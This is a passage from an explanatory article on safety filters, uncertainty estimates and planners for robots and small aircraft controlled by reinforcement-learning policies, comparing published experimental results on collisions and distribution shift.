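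In a further test, the obstacles no longer avoided the robot, and the estimated uncertainty did not rise significantly, even though this kind of change can be very dangerous. The pedestrian policies that Yao and colleagues trained with PPO collided in almost half of their episodes after a similar change. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that dropout may underestimate uncertainty, or that the new obstacles may not have looked new, because a cooperative obstacle also moves in a straight line while it is far away. If the second explanation is right, a better estimate of uncertainty would not solve the problem, because networks that learned from the same simulator can agree with each other and all be wrong.

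Neither study used DQN. A DQN could have several sets of Q-values, like the five that EDE used to guide exploration, but a safeguard would avoid actions whose Q-values differ across the sets instead of trying them. Lütjens and colleagues prefer to predict collisions separately, because the uncertainty in a Q-value mixes several goals. For example, five networks might give different estimates of how long a route will take while all predicting that it is clear. A separate collision predictor could also run beside a DQN.

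### When stopping is not safe

Kahn's robots respond to uncertainty by slowing down. But Lütjens and colleagues left speed out of their uncertainty penalty, because slowing or stopping can be dangerous on a highway or near someone trying to cause a collision.

In the earlier example of an approaching obstacle, the robot has 1 second before the collision, and stopping instantly would only extend that to 1.33 seconds. If the robot has to move 0.4 metres aside to get clear, that takes 0.8 seconds at its speed of 0.5 metres per second, so a robot that can move sideways would escape. The TurtleBot would have to turn first.

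The right fallback therefore depends on what the obstacle is doing. Stopping is usually safe in front of a wall, but a car that brakes halfway across an intersection may stop in the path of traffic it would otherwise have cleared. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop at all. A filter that replaces every unsafe action with a stop is safe only if other moving objects nearby also stop or go around.

### Choosing the best worst case

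Safeguards can also account for small measurement errors. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) presents one such method and tests it on DQN. An ordinary DQN uses an obstacle's measured position as if it were exact. This method considers every position within a set error bound of the measurement, finds the lowest Q-value each action could have across those positions, and chooses the action whose lowest value is highest. The numbers below are invented.

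| Action | Q-value at the measured position | Lowest Q-value within the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Slightly left | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Sharp left | 0.60 | 0.55 |

An ordinary DQN drives straight ahead, while the robust version turns sharply left because that action has a value of 0.55 even at the worst position within the bound.

Finding the exact lowest value would take too long on a moving robot, so the method calculates a guaranteed lower limit by passing ranges through the network, much as a verifier does. The calculation took 1.85 milliseconds per decision for 11 actions, compared with 0.30 milliseconds for the ordinary network. When the error bound was small, a slower calculation with tighter limits chose the same action more than 99% of the time.

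Everett and colleagues tested a simulated vehicle that drove at a constant 1 metre per second and chose among 11 changes of direction. They added errors only to its measurement of another vehicle's position. The errors were either random or designed to mislead the network. Collisions fell as the bound widened. The average reward rose until the bound reached about 0.1 in the simulator's units and dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. At a bound of 2, the vehicle drove away from the obstacle and never reached its goal.

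This may be partly because very cautious movements took the vehicle into positions unlike those in training, and its Q-values were unreliable there. A safeguard against sensor error can therefore cause distribution shift.

Wider bounds also reduced collisions with a vehicle that deliberately aimed at the robot, even though the measurements were exact. The robot kept a larger distance in case the other vehicle was closer than it appeared, which left more room for unexpected movements. Reward improved less than it did with sensor errors.

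The method assumes the Q-values are correct, so it offers little protection against the thin pole. The lidar reading may be accurate, and the network may still overrate driving forward at that reading and at every similar one. If the lowest value for "forward" is 0.30 and the lowest for turning left is 0.26, the robust version also drives forward and hits the pole.

Choosing the bound is difficult even for ordinary sensor noise. If errors follow a bell curve, a bound of two standard deviations covers about 95% of the errors in one coordinate. In a plane, both coordinates must fall within the bound, which happens only about 91% of the time. With ten independent readings a second, the robot would receive almost one reading per second outside the bound, on average.

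### A planner that starts from the learned policy

A stronger safeguard plans a whole movement instead of correcting one action. Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026), in *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, built one for a small fixed-wing aircraft with a depth camera. A policy trained with TD3 proposes a manoeuvre for the next 1.1 seconds. The planner simulates 1,024 variations of it with random disturbances and searches for a plan that has, with 95% confidence, at most a 10% chance of breaking the safety limits. A learned value function estimates how good each variation's final position is for reaching the goal.

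The comparison planner had no learned parts. It built a map, searched for a route with A\* and avoided areas the camera had not yet covered. Training and the first test used rooms with upright cylinders. The shifted test added one horizontal bar to each room, and the last test used a real aircraft. In simulation, a flight succeeded if the aircraft reached the goal and stayed at least 0.6 metres from the obstacles it had detected, so a failure was not always a crash.

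| Test | Flights per method | Policy alone | Planner without learning | Guided planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms like those in training | 100 | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| Horizontal bar added | 100 | 46% | 76% | 76% |
| Real aircraft | 10 | 40% | 40% | 80% |

The guided planner did 30 percentage points better than the policy alone when the bar appeared. Its 10% limit on the chance of failure applies to one short plan at a time, so the guarantee does not cover the whole flight. If ten successive plans each had an independent 10% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 65%. The planner is designed to keep the risk well below the limit.

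The planner also needs a correct model of how the vehicle moves. In an experiment with a small car, Polevoy and colleagues trained the policy with the wrong distance between the front and rear wheels, 0.5 metres instead of 0.33. That policy broke the safety limits six times in 20 real-world runs. The guided planner used the correct distance and never broke them, though it got stuck four times. A safeguard can compensate for a policy that learned the wrong motion model, but only if the safeguard's own model is better. The team did not test a planner with a wrong model.

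### What the learned policy still adds

In the shifted test, the planner without any learned parts succeeded exactly as often as the guided one. This supports the objection that a strong filter or planner is mainly responsible for avoiding unfamiliar obstacles, and that the learned policy is an unnecessary complication. Earlier results support it too. The handwritten rule at road intersections had no collisions while the DQN had some, and two simple rules protected the magnetic microrobot as well as its DQN did.

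The objection seems right about avoiding the bar. But the learned parts lowered the aircraft's penalty score on successful flights by about 30%. They also replaced the map and the route search. A planner without a map, a route search or learned parts succeeded in only 52% of the familiar rooms. On the real aircraft, the guided planner succeeded in eight of ten flights and the other planner in four, which is encouraging but could be chance.

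The learned parts also depended on each other. When the team kept the value function but stopped using the policy's proposals as a starting point, success in the familiar rooms fell from 90% to 3%. They suggest that the value function was unreliable for manoeuvres the policy would not have chosen, because it had learned mostly from the policy's flights. A DQN's Q-values could mislead a planner in the same way.

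A simple filter relies on the policy even more. The humanoid's barrier filter can keep it away from a railing, but has no information about which staircase leads to the goal. The policy found its way between floors without a map, climbing 10 metres in one trial. Replacing the policy would have required a map and a conventional planner.

The share of actions that a filter changes shows roughly how much of the steering the policy does itself. The shield of Corsi and colleagues overrode about one action in twelve on average, so the policy was steering most of the time. But a low share can also mean that the filter is missing obstacles.

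Training with the filter on can make the policy more dependent on it. If the filter blocks every collision, the DQN's replay memory contains no crashes. The robot may then perform perfectly until the filter's sensor fails, leaving it to rely on a network that was never trained on a collision.
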